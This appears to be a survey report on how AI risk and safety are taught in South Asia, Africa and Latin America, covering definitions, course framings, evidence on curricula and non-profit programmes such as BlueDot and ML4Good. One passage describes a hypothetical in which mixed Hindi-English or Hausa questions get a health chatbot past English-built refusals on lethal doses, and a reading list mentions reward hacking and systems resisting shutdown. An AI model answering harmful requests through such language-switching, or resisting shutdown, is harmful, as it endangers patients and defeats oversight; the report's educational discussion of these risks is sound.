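# How AI risk and safety are taught outside elite Western institutions

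## Who teaches AI risk, where, and what the words mean

Courses on artificial intelligence (AI) risk cover what can go wrong when people build and use AI systems, and what engineers, users and governments can do about it. Universities, non-profit groups, companies and governments teach them in South Asia, Africa and Latin America. These providers disagree about which risks matter most, and they often use the same words for different things. Many writers call these regions the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, prefer "Global Majority", which they define by economic marginalisation and racialisation and extend to the Caribbean and Oceania.

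### Elite Western institutions and the rest

"Elite Western institutions" here means the small group of American and British universities, AI laboratories and research institutes where AI safety formed as a field. AI safety is work to prevent AI accidents, misuse of AI and loss of human control over it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about catastrophic risk, the risk that advanced AI will cause global harm, up to human extinction. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned these worries into five technical research problems. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) includes among the early landmarks a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the opening of the Centre for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in August 2016, and a conference at Asilomar, California,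 in January 2017, whose principles several thousand AI researchers signed.

Much of the growth happened outside university classrooms. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem apart from academia. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four ways the ideas spread: online community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. People in the field call this kind of work field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people so that a research or policy field grows.

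Anyone with English and an internet connection can read a forum, but mentors, jobs and money are harder to reach from a distance. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists two mentoring programmes, seven research institutes and four funders for newcomers. At least four of the institutes (ARC, CHAI, Constellation and FAR AI) are in Berkeley, California, and one of the funders is Britain's AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks.

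The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) and the University of Cape Town are outside this group but are elite in their own countries. The IITs admit undergraduates through a highly competitive national exam, and Cape Town regularly ranks at or near the top of African universities. Employers and foreign graduate schools know both names. But none of these universities hosted the institutes where the field began, and a student there who wants a mentor in AI safety will often have to look abroad or online.

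In India and much of South Asia, an ordinary affiliated college teaches a syllabus that its parent university writes, and its students sit that university's exams. A lecturer who wants to spend two weeks on AI risk has to wait for the university to revise the syllabus or teach the material outside assessed hours. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Aryee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable gap in Africa, where students at urban universities have more AI courses and better computing facilities than students at smaller or rural ones. Courses at an IIT or the University of Cape Town are therefore a poor guide to what most students in the same country learn.

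### Safety, ethics, responsible AI and governance

Some authors use "AI safety" much more broadly than the definition above. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the view that the field includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They argue that this view is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work. Writers on the Global South often favour the broad sense. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution in Washington, includes algorithmic bias in AI safety, along with alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend) and threats to human existence. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* includes a definition from the Global Center on AI Governance that covers security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental,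 technical and existential risks.

The choice of definition affects any count of courses. A law seminar about biased policing software counts as AI safety teaching under the wide definition but not the narrow one. Under the wide definition, a country may already have a fair amount of such teaching. From here on, this report uses "AI safety" in the narrow sense, except where a named author uses the wide one.

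A typical AI safety lesson might cover reward hacking, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. Students watch a program that earns points in a simulated boat race by circling forever through the same bonus targets, then work out how its designers could have caught the fault before release.

AI ethics concentrates on present harms, meaning those from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and poor working conditions. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to the institutions and historical inequities behind the system. In an ethics lesson, students might compare how often a loan-approval model wrongly rejects women and men, then debate whether past repayment records are fair evidence.

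Responsible AI is the label that companies, governments and many universities use for fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability in building and using AI. It shares most of its vocabulary with ethics but is usually aimed at people at work. A lesson might have trainees fill in a pre-launch review for a customer-service chatbot, recording where the data came from, what customers will read about the chatbot, and who is responsible for mistakes.

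AI governance covers the laws, standards and public bodies that control how people develop and use AI. Okolo and Raji compare a Nigerian bill, which requires risk assessment without sorting systems by level of risk, with the European Union's AI Act, which has four levels. Their comparison could be the basis of a good lesson in which students take a faulty hiring system and decide which official could order a company to withdraw it under each text.

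Safety and ethics researchers also tend to work in separate communities. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. The categories are rough because they are based on keyword counts. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both vocabularies, so the split is clearer in whom researchers work with than in what they study. A standing complaint among ethics researchers is that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, while safety researchers object that calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to act on.

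Safety has lately grown faster than ethics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that safety's share of accepted papers at the conferences under study rose from 0.5% in 2020 (34 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (1,282 papers), just past ethics at 6.0%. This growth presumably gives course designers a reason to put "safety" in a title whatever the course covers. Neither field originated in the Global South. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both to the mid-2010s and connects ethics with two international conferences, AIES and FAccT, that developed in the same academic world. A course in Dhaka or Lima that opens with algorithmic bias may therefore be following an imported syllabus too.

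### Kinds of teaching

| Kind | Who usually runs it | Who attends | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree courses | Universities and colleges | Enrolled students, for anything from one session to a full semester | Syllabi and examination papers |
| Mass online courses | Universities, companies, non-profits | Anyone with internet access | Enrolment and completion counts |
| Reading groups | Volunteers, often students | Small groups that meet to discuss set texts | Often no more than a sign-up sheet |
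| Non-profit bootcamps and fellowships | Charities, usually with philanthropic money | Applicants whom the organisers select | Application numbers, participant surveys, lists of alumni |
| Commercial bootcamps | Training companies | Fee-payers who want a job | Advertised placement rates |
| Government skills programmes | Ministries and agencies, often with company partners | Students and job-seekers in large numbers | Totals trained, set against a target |
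| Training for officials | Universities, non-profits, international bodies | Civil servants and regulators | Attendance lists |

A fellowship is a selective programme, lasting weeks or months, in which participants study or do research with a mentor. A commercial bootcamp is a short, intensive course that a company sells and promotes as a route to a job. The free bootcamps on AI safety are non-profit and recruit differently. Organisers in AI safety use "talent pipeline" to mean the sequence from first course to fellowship to paid work in the field.

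Some programmes fit more than one of these rows. Okolo mentions the ILINA Program, which runs seminars and fellowships for African researchers, and AI Safety Colombia, which combines research with courses and events. The University of Cape Town (2025) advertised a five-week online course on AI ethics and policy to professionals, graduate students, officials and regulators, so it is partly university teaching and partly training for government.

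### Five framings of one failure

A framing is a course's account of the main problem with AI, whom it affects and who should solve it. Five framings cover most of the teaching in these regions: catastrophic risk, rights and justice, engineering reliability, responsible use and compliance, and national development.

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes people in the Global South using language models "off the shelf", with safety filters designed in English, and discusses safety failures in mixed-language text such as Hindi-English and Arabic-English. Suppose a clinic in northern India uses such a model as a chatbot for health advice. Asked in English how much of a drug would kill a person, the chatbot might refuse, but it might answer the same question in the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians type. Its everyday advice on doses might also be worse in that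 mixture. A clinic in northern Nigeria might have the same problems with questions in Hausa, though this is an extrapolation from the paper's examples.

With a catastrophic-risk framing, the teacher presents the chatbot as a small example of how training that produces good behaviour in one setting can fail to carry over to another. If switching languages gets the chatbot to answer a question about a drug that it would otherwise refuse, the same method may work for a question about a dangerous pathogen. The class discusses whether any safeguard of this kind would hold in a far more capable system, and tries to find the gaps before a malicious user does.

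The rights and justice approach focuses on the patients. Its main questions are why Hausa speakers got the untested version, who made money from it, and where an injured patient can complain. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* leans toward this approach, since it treats multilingual safety as a question of fairness and participation and argues that the harms from gaps in it fall mostly on people who are already marginalized.

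In an engineering-reliability course, students measure refusal rates and dosage errors in each language, write a test set with native speakers, and agree on a maximum error rate for releasing the product. Such a course can omit both extinction and injustice.

Training in responsible use and compliance is for the nurse and the clinic manager, who cannot change the model. They learn to check each dose against a printed reference, keep patients' names out of the chatbot, tell patients when a machine drafted the advice, and follow the data-protection law. *Prompt Engineering for Responsible Generative AI Use in African Education* (2026), a report on three days of training, also fits this category because its recommendations include guidelines on authorship, academic integrity and citation.

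A teacher who frames AI in terms of national development sees dependence on a foreign product as the problem, and Hausa data, local engineers, local companies and the course itself as the remedy. African governments mostly talk about AI this way. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found a near-universal emphasis on development in their policy frameworks and public statements. Where safety came up, it mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs.

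One lesson can use several of these framings, and its title rarely shows which one dominates. *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) uses "AI safety and robustness" as a heading for topics such as resistance to adversarial inputs and reliable behaviour in real-world settings, which are largely matters of engineering reliability. The assessed work is a better guide, along with who the course expects to act, whether a researcher, a regulator, a user or a ministry.

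### What the teaching is for

People who design and fund these courses also disagree about their purpose. Some want to prepare students to work on catastrophic risk anywhere in the world. Others want to start with the harms that people in the region already face, and see the usual emphasis on distant scenarios as a Western preoccupation. Advocates of regional institutions want Africa, South Asia and Latin America to build a safety field of their own, with local researchers, funding and AI safety institutes. Many governments, employers and students care most about job skills.

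These views about purpose do not match the framings one to one. A fellowship in Nairobi could teach almost nothing but catastrophic risk and still aim to build an African field.

### What kind of evidence exists

No independent survey appears to cover the teaching of AI risk and safety across South Asia, Africa and Latin America. The available evidence consists of scattered national studies, most of them about AI ethics rather than AI safety, and figures that programmes publish about themselves.

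Syllabi give the most reliable counts. Mittal and colleagues examined 3,395 syllabi from India's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions as of June 2025 and found substantive AI ethics content in 75. The sample largely excludes ordinary affiliated colleges, and the researchers suspect that it over-represents instructors who are comfortable posting their materials. In *¿Cómo integrar la ética aplicada a la inteligencia artificial en el currículo?*, Arriagada Bruneau and Arias checked 47 undergraduate and 24 master's programmes at 37 Chilean universities up to November 2023. They point out that a lecturer may teach ethics without any official document mentioning it, so a syllabus count can miss some teaching. It can also include sessions that lecturers dropped when time ran short.

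Surveys and interviews get closer to people's experience but rest on small, uneven groups. Aryee and colleagues had 156 responses from five African countries, 57.8% of them from Ghana. Only 3.9%, or about six people, were from Zambia, yet the study reports a profile of AI topics for that country. The survey questions concern access, industry links and readiness for work much more than risk. For Bangladesh, Sultana, Samad and colleagues (2026), in *Bangladesh's AI Readiness*, combined a review of 35 university programmes with 59 interviews, and report that AI ethics teaching is almost entirely absent. The team deliberately chose the students, lecturers and industry staff it interviewed, and does not claim that they represent the country. The paper mentions about six hours of audio, although 59 interviews of 45 to 60 minutes would fill at least 44 hours. The programme review is probably the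 safer evidence.

It is even harder to establish whether students learn anything. *AI ethics education* (Hillis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues) reviewed 43 studies of university teaching worldwide and found that most were conceptual or descriptive and that evaluations relied on students' self-reports. The review included only work in English, so it excluded Latin American research published in Spanish and Portuguese. *Integrating Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Syllabus in University and Co-Teaching* (Awuor, 2026) adds evidence from Kenya, also based on students' perceptions. *Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum* (Adedeji, Tchakounté and Yusuff, 2026) proposes a framework for African schools but leaves classroom trials to a later programme.

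Nearly all the numbers on reading groups, fellowships and bootcamps come from the organisers. Enrolment counts measure reach, but many who enrol never finish. Alumni who found good jobs are probably more likely to answer a follow-up survey than those who drifted away. Even an honest and complete survey would not show a programme's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference it made compared with what its participants would have done without it. The most selective fellowships, for example, choose people who were likely to do well anyway. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* reports that the region's two best-known programmes have closed. Once a programme's staff have gone, probably nobody keeps track of its alumni.

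## The view that teaching should prepare people to work on catastrophic risk

The organisers of most free non-profit courses on AI safety broadly believe that advanced AI may cause a global catastrophe and that too few people work on preventing one. They want to find and train people all over the world because many who could help live far from the few places where training is concentrated. Courses based on this reasoning have run in India, Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, mostly with English-language material that British and French non-profits wrote or selected.

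### The case, premise by premise

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), who work with the ILINA Program in Kenya, summarize the first premise in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* Nobody can yet fully understand or guide what happens inside a neural network when it makes a decision, but developers keep building stronger systems whose abilities increasingly resemble human ones. Following the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, Abungu and colleagues see the greatest danger in systems that outperform the best humans at high-level tasks, make and carry out plans using a model of the real world, and have strategic awareness, which roughly means understanding what they could gain from power over people and their surroundings. They ask readers to accept that such systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe and refer them elsewhere for the full argument.

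Even a modest chance of catastrophe could justify a good deal of effort if the loss would be global, so the premise does not require catastrophe to be likely. But a student who thinks the chance is close to zero has no reason to consider the other premises, and they will not change that student's mind.

The usual evidence for the second premise is how few people work in the field. BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit that has offered free courses on AI risk since 2022, stated on its home page in November 2026 that only a few thousand people work on making AI go well. In a field that small, one more good researcher is a noticeable addition, unlike one more cardiologist in medicine. But BlueDot gives no source for the figure and does not define what counts as this work. It also reports more than 10,000 alumni on the same page, so either most of them do something else or the definition is narrow.

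A small field does not necessarily need more beginners, either. If it is short of mentors, salaries or workable ideas, an introductory course mostly adds to the number of people waiting to enter the field.

The third premise looks safer. Ability is surely not confined to the cities that have AI safety institutes and research offices, and the mentors and jobs are mostly in those cities. It is less clear who benefits. A student with top marks from an IIT may well reach Berkeley or London without help, so a fellowship that recruits that student changes little. The argument is stronger for an equally able student at an ordinary affiliated college whom no foreign laboratory has heard of. By this reasoning, programmes should search hardest outside the best-known universities, but several of the programmes below concentrate on those universities.

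The phrase "wherever they live" could mean that a good researcher from Lagos is as useful in London as one from Leeds, or that there is useful work to do in Lagos.

### Why countries without leading AI companies might matter

Abungu and colleagues defend the second reading. They observe that research on governing catastrophic AI risk concentrates on the United States, China and Europe, and cite a 2023 hiring round in which Open Philanthropy, then by far the largest funder in the area, preferred policy candidates who specialised in the US, the EU, the UK or China. They argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could influence the outcome more than most people assume, and make four claims in support.

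Their first claim is that if a government or company in one of these countries builds a supercomputer big enough to train very capable AI, the country's laws start to matter for everybody. The same is true if AI developers rent computing power from data centres there.

The second involves the people who rate AI outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), workers compare a model's answers and choose the better one. The developer trains another model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model to produce answers the other scores highly. If developers keep using this method and hiring raters in the Global South, governments there can set conditions on the work.

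Third, some developers release powerful models openly, and anyone with modest resources can then fine-tune them (train them further for a new purpose). A group in Bangalore or São Paulo could make a fairly safe model dangerous, and only the local authorities would be able to stop it.

The fourth claim, about treaties, is that Global South countries have helped write and use international rules before, and that the stories they told about those rules made a difference. Abungu and colleagues give two examples. In climate negotiations, the story was that a low-carbon transition would hold back economic growth. In disputes over drug patents, it was that public health matters more than intellectual property. They then ask what would happen if the same countries decided that highly capable AI was essential to their development.

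The first three claims depend on how companies happen to build AI. For instance, if developers replace human raters with automated feedback, the second becomes much weaker. The treaty argument does not depend on any one technique and is probably the most durable of the four. But a country that can strengthen an agreement can usually weaken it too. The emphasis on development that *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* found in African policy documents resembles the story that worries Abungu and colleagues.

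Size and wealth matter too. India and Brazil are very large, and Singapore is rich. The argument seems harder to apply to Nepal or Malawi, except as members of a negotiating bloc.

If the argument is right, a student in Delhi would need to learn how Indian law treats data centres, what contracts the rating companies sign, and how India negotiates at the United Nations, as well as how neural networks fail.

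### BlueDot's courses

Most students at the non-profit BlueDot Impact begin with its *AGI Strategy* course. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The course is free and takes 25 hours, over either five days or five weeks. For each unit, students read and write for three hours, then join a two-hour video call with about eight others and a facilitator. BlueDot tells applicants that it does not care about their CVs, and it tries to place them in groups that fit their time zone.

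The outline from April 2026, in BlueDot Impact's *Racing to a Better Future*, has five units:

1. Students start from the question of what future they want.
2. They study what drives AI progress, including the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.
3. They map the threats and choose from four for closer study: concentration of power, gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing influence as AI takes over their roles), catastrophic pandemics, and the collapse of critical infrastructure.
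4. They look at defences in three layers, which are preventing dangerous training, constraining what dangerous systems can do, and withstanding whatever gets through.
5. They pick a focus, spend an hour going deeper into it, and write a plan for contributing.

The four threats do not include discrimination or poor working conditions, an omission that critics of this approach emphasize. The last unit shows the course's purpose most clearly, because it ends with a career plan rather than the exam or essay that a university course on the same subject would probably have.

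BlueDot Impact's 30-hour *Technical AI Safety* course is also free, but BlueDot expects more of applicants. They should know roughly how developers train a language model, and that training works by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score. BlueDot offers a two-hour self-paced course that covers enough of this. It says it wants researchers, engineers, and early-career people who are "at a top university or recently graduated". Others may apply, but the mention of top universities is odd for an organisation whose case rests on overlooked ability.

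BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI*, from May 2026, outlines a course in which students first cover ways of training safer models, such as choosing better data. They then study evaluations, which test what a model can do and tends to do, and choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta as a case study of how companies run them. The fourth unit covers interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. In the fifth, students assume that some harm will get past the earlier measures and plan defences against it. The sixth covers jobs and fellowships.

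The third course is the most relevant to Abungu and colleagues' argument. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* described it in November 2026 as a free, 40-hour course that requires no technical qualification. It covers policy and institutional decisions about the most capable AI, but not corporate compliance or companies' internal rules. BlueDot says the course "draws heavily on US examples" and also covers the UK, the EU, China and international coordination.

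BlueDot Impact's *The Proposal Landscape* lists the six units as of August 2026. Students learn to check claims about new models, partly by reading a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks. They map who depends on whom, compare proposals for governing AI, and argue against the one they prefer. They also consider how governments could act if AI progress became very fast. The fifth unit lists five contested questions, three of which BlueDot still marked as work in progress in August. One of those three was the prospect of international AI governance, where Abungu and colleagues see an opportunity for the Global South.

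In the last unit, BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, students spend an hour or two writing down what they now believe, what needs doing, and what they can offer. They decide whether the bottleneck in each task is talent, money, political will or something else, so BlueDot at least leaves the second premise open for discussion. They say how they would spend a million-dollar grant, and choose an action for the next 30 days and a plan for six months. One prompt, about location, reads "DC? London? SF? Brussels? Beijing? Nairobi?" By then, a student in Nairobi will have read mostly about Washington, and will have to work out much of the answer without local examples.

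Some of the general material does seem useful outside elite Western institutions. A participant who works on science and innovation in Nigeria wrote in *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course* that the best thing about the course was its attention to incentives, coordination failures and institutional capacity. This is the opinion of one volunteer who finished the course. But weak institutions and badly aligned incentives are familiar subjects in Nigerian public life, and they may be an easier introduction to AI risk than a technical account of neural networks.

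### A textbook and a bootcamp

BlueDot mostly selects readings that other people wrote, while *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is a textbook written for the French Center for AI Safety. The first of its nine chapters covers why AI systems may keep getting more capable. The second sorts the risks into misuse by people, misalignment (systems failing in ways nobody intended), and systemic risks (those that arise when AI interacts with other complex systems). The third sorts possible remedies in the same way, and the fourth covers governance by companies, states and international bodies.

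The other five chapters are more technical:

- **Evaluations** are of three kinds. Some test what a system can do, some what it tends to do by default, and some whether people could keep control of it under adversarial conditions.
- **Specification** is the problem of telling a system what we want. The program that circled for bonus points in the boat race is an example of designers getting it wrong.
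- **Generalization** is about what a system learns from its training. Suppose a delivery robot trains only in buildings where the lift is next to the front door. It may learn to head for the door, and nobody will notice until it enters a building with the lift at the back.
- **Scalable oversight** is the search for ways to supervise systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. One method breaks a task into smaller pieces that a person can judge. Another has two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
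- **Interpretability** includes a technique called activation patching. A researcher runs a model on two different prompts, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and sees whether the answer changes. If it does, that part of the network probably helps to produce the answer.

In a 2025 funding proposal, also titled *AI Safety Atlas*, the team justifies this approach by arguing that one clear explanation could save every newcomer hours of piecing the field together from scattered papers and forum posts. That work presumably takes longer for someone reading alone in a second language. The proposal included professional translations, with Mandarin first and volunteers available for French, German and Portuguese. Portuguese would help students in Brazil, Angola and Mozambique. The proposal did not list Spanish, Hindi, Bengali or Swahili.

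ML4Good, a non-profit bootcamp that began in France in 2022, uses the *Atlas* as its core reading. ML4Good (2026) describes its participants as people who want to work on reducing "catastrophic and existential AI risk". In July 2024, ML4Good and the Condor Initiative offered a ten-day camp in Brazil for people with some coding experience. The camp was free except for travel.

The main technical work of those ten days was a set of building projects. Students wrote their own version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They coded the step that turns text into numbers, the layers that let the model weigh earlier words against each other, and the output that gives a probability for each possible next word. They also ran RLHF and tried interpretability techniques on GPT models. Such code adjusts a very large set of numbers until the predictions improve, and no line in it specifies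 honesty or safety. People who have written it themselves can see why the resulting behaviour is hard to guarantee.

Talks and workshops covered evaluations, models of risk, and corporate and international governance. Students spent an afternoon reading research on a topic of their choice and two and a half days on a project, and finished with career planning and individual mentoring. When ML4Good announced a camp in Colombia for April 2025, this time with AI Safety Colombia, it described the programme in almost exactly the same words and did not mention any local content.

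The fullest account of a single day comes from outside the three regions. *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* (2025), written by a participant, describes sessions from 9:00 a.m. to 7:30 p.m., after required reading of the first three *Atlas* chapters. Participants had about ten hours for projects, and many used their projects to set up ways of holding each other to their plans for fellowships or field-building. The writer had arrived unsure about entering the field and left thinking that people could start without an advanced degree.

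ML4Good has since changed its format. The camps it announced for spring 2026 lasted eight days and were all in English, with 10 to 20 hours of preparation. They were divided into two tracks. The governance track, which ML4Good first ran in France in July 2025, includes communication training and public speaking practice. South Africa had a camp on each track in April 2026. The camps scheduled for the following summer and autumn were all in Britain and France, with one in East Asia expected.

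Carolina Oliveira, then on the ML4Good staff, told Gaspar in an interview that the bootcamp had begun mainly with students but now also looked for people with work experience, because its board expected powerful AI sooner and wanted graduates who could contribute immediately. ML4Good selects applicants more for their motivation and future plans than for their technical background. It added a 15-minute interview after language models made it easy to fake enthusiasm in writing. Selecting for motivation may help capable people without degrees from famous universities, but someone who must keep a job to support a family can look less committed than someone who is free to leave one.

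### How local groups adapt the material

Students at IIT Delhi could join one of the closest copies of a BlueDot course in 2023. AISCF IIT Delhi's *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship* lists an introductory week followed by seven weeks of readings from BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals course, an earlier curriculum than the ones above:

| Week | Topic | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | What very capable AI might look like |
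| 2 | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence | Rewarding the wrong thing, and why systems with different goals might all seek resources or resist being switched off |
| 3 | Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that fits the training but fails elsewhere |
| 4 | Task decomposition for scalable oversight | Splitting hard tasks into pieces that people can check |
| 5 | Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight | Using one AI system to expose another's mistakes |
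| 6 | Interpretability | Looking inside the model |
| 7 | Agent foundations or AI governance, and careers | The theory of goal-directed systems, or laws and institutions, then next steps |

None of the headings is specific to India, but the organisers adapted the course to the campus. They handed out printed readings a week ahead, paused for exams, and ran separate groups for students with research experience in machine learning, an introduction to it, or little or no background. AISCF IIT Delhi wrote on its site that the weekly group should instil a "safety-first mindset". Only IIT Delhi students could apply, so the fellowship reached people whom foreign laboratories were already likely to notice.

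AI Safety India sought a wider reach with a ten-week online course, scheduled to start in June 2025 and open to applicants anywhere. *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, its funding request, which raised no money, explains that the team added weekly coding exercises and small projects to the *Atlas* because existing introductions taught theory without much practice. The course had eight weeks of core material followed by a two-week supervised project. AI Safety India named the National Institute of Technology in Agartala, in India's far north-east, and Chhatrapati Shivaji Maharaj University as partners. Students at either would test the third premise better than students at an IIT.

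Axiom Futures, also in India, gave much more support to far fewer people. Its pilot fellowship, launched in June 2024, offered two months of full-time research with mentors from leading AI safety labs and institutions. Fellows received a stipend, housing, an office in Bangalore and a funded week in London. The trip suggests that the organisers expected fellows to find useful contacts in London. Axiom Futures also ran an online course on AI safety careers.

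In Argentina, the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) uses BlueDot's alignment course and adds in-person sessions. In BAISH's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, participants work through the course at home for two or three hours a week, then meet on Friday afternoons. Nine of the 13 sessions are discussions, and participants spend the other four on a small project with a mentor. To earn a certificate, they must attend seven of the nine discussions and finish the project. The hub has a website in Spanish, but the readings are in English, so applicants need good English, which rules out many Argentine students regardless of their ability.

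The Nigerian course, the APEx Programme (AI Safety Pathways Exploration), departs furthest from its sources. It is for Nigerian and African students and assumes no technical background. An optional opening week covers basic AI terms. In the first core week, students map the field, correct common misconceptions, and discuss gaps in African governance and the lack of African representation. In the second, they compare kinds of work, including technical research, policy, field-building, communications and responsible AI in industry. In the third, they assess their skills and write a personal plan. In the fourth, they present the plan and meet possible mentors.

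Most of the organisations on APEx's reading list are the usual British and American ones, including BlueDot, but students bring a new question to the readings about what someone can contribute from Nigeria. APEx has four core weeks and spends two of them largely on the student's own plan, which leaves little time for the technical ideas that the Delhi fellowship covered in six weeks.

The Kenyan programme is broader, covering animal welfare and global catastrophic risk, especially from AI and biotechnology. ILINA Program (2024) invited African undergraduates to a 12-week seminar on these subjects, in person in Nairobi or online. Recent graduates could apply for a fellowship that added three months of mentored research and paid $3,500. Abungu and colleagues also developed their case for the influence of Global South countries at ILINA, so at least one local group has produced its own arguments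 as well as teaching imported ones.

| Programme | Language of materials | Price | Who can enter | Latest dated activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | English | Free | Anyone, by application | December 2026 |
| ML4Good | English | Free, travel extra | People who have taken a first step in AI safety | South Africa, April 2026; Europe, autumn 2026 |
| AISCF IIT Delhi | English | Free | IIT Delhi students | 2023 |
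| AI Safety India | English | Free | No safety background needed; Python helps | June 2025 |
| Axiom Futures | English | Pays a stipend | Advanced students and professionals | 2024–25 |
| BAISH | English | None listed | People with good English | 2026 |
| APEx Programme | English | Free | Nigerian and African students | May 2026 |
| ILINA Program | English | Pays fellows | African undergraduates and recent graduates | 2024 |

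The programmes without a 2026 date may have continued without announcing it.

Condor Camp held short residential events for Brazilian students who might one day work on catastrophic risks. In *Condor Camp*, the Brazilian university Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) describes the camp as an annual immersion in the world's most critical problems and the future of humanity, under a headline that calls these "humanitarian problems". Seven of the 17 places for Brazilians at the third camp, in Mexico City, went to students from FGV's School of Applied Mathematics.

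### How the pitch changed

In 2023, a field-builder who had worked on Condor Camp and had talked with dozens of people running similar projects in poorer countries gave a history of this broad language, describing three phases the work had gone through in about a year. The field-builder called the account a rough draft and warned that it lumps very different countries together.

Until November 2022, money was fairly easy to get and new projects started in many places, often under inexperienced organisers. They usually presented AI risk, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as part of longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a moral priority. This was poorly received in countries with urgent poverty and disease, where appeals on behalf of people not yet born invited comparison with people already in need. Many organisers disliked making such appeals, and some talked instead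 about how a rare disaster makes ordinary problems worse, citing the damage COVID-19 had done to schools, hospitals and economic growth.

The second phase began when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the field, collapsed in November 2022. Funding shrank and the remaining grantmakers slowed. Scandals over racism and sexual harassment in the same circles did further damage. The Condor Camp organiser had heard of professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico warning newcomers that AI safety work was unrigorous and resembled a doomsday cult. Several projects stalled, and some organisers, who had family bills to pay, had moved on by the time new money arrived.

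AI risk became much easier to raise from March 2023. ChatGPT had given people direct experience of a capable system, and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had put the dangers of AI in the news. People were willing to consider even extreme scenarios. Organisers could now talk about AI directly, without bringing up future generations, and Condor Camp moved towards AI safety.

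The organiser thought popularity brought its own risks because, with so many groups competing for attention, an official who met an unprepared advocate might dismiss the whole field and listen to someone else. New organisers who wanted to influence national policy straight away were usually making a mistake, in the organiser's view. The organiser advised them to start by teaching a small group of colleagues, seek criticism early, and approach decision-makers only after building a record and getting good feedback from experienced people. By that standard, the Delhi and Buenos Aires reading groups were sensible places to start.

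The organiser acknowledged two reasons to move faster. Public interest might fade, and whoever speaks first often sets the terms of a debate. These reasons are more persuasive in a country where no one else is raising the subject. Still, a bad first meeting with a ministry is harder to undo than a poor reading group, which wastes a few people's evenings.

The other warning is more serious, because it suggests that the teaching could do harm. The organiser had met people from poorer countries who found the safety arguments convincing, emigrated to take up fellowships, and ended up working in laboratories to make AI more capable. At a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, at least three others had said they wanted to work on AI apps. Government officials who hear how powerful AI will become may similarly conclude that their country needs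 to catch up. Someone who accepts the first premise has to count all of this against the programmes.

One reader replied that the worry mattered less by then, since the race to build capable AI was already under way and a few more recruits would hardly change it. The organiser partly agreed, but said careless teaching could still lead people into ineffective work or turn a country against the subject. The reader's point is fair for any single graduate, but it is awkward as a general defence of the programmes. If a few extra people make little difference to a large industry, the programmes have to show that so few can matter in a small field.

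Safety work also overlaps with work that makes models more capable. Interpretability research, for example, can make a model safer and can help engineers improve it. BlueDot's list of places where its alumni work begins with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which have safety teams but also build the most capable models. BlueDot says that some of its alumni are on those safety teams, but the list does not separate safety jobs from jobs building models.

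## The view that teaching should start from harms people already face

Critics of these courses think they should start with the harms people already face, the rights of those people, and the question of who has the power to stop the harms. AI systems already discriminate against people, watch them and collect their data, and the companies that build them rely on badly paid workers in poorer countries. Much of the thinking behind this view comes from two Ethiopian-born researchers, Abeba Birhane and Timnit Gebru.

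### Harms that need no forecast

Kenya planned a national biometric identity scheme that people could join only if they already had papers such as an ID card and a birth certificate. As Birhane explains in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), some ethnic and religious minorities have long struggled to get those papers, so the scheme risked shutting them out of jobs, travel and business registration. In Johannesburg, the company Vumacam runs surveillance cameras whose software flags "unusual behaviour". Birhane reports that most of the people it flags are black, and that many are manual labourers such as construction workers. Lending apps collect people's browsing history, likes and locations to decide who is creditworthy.

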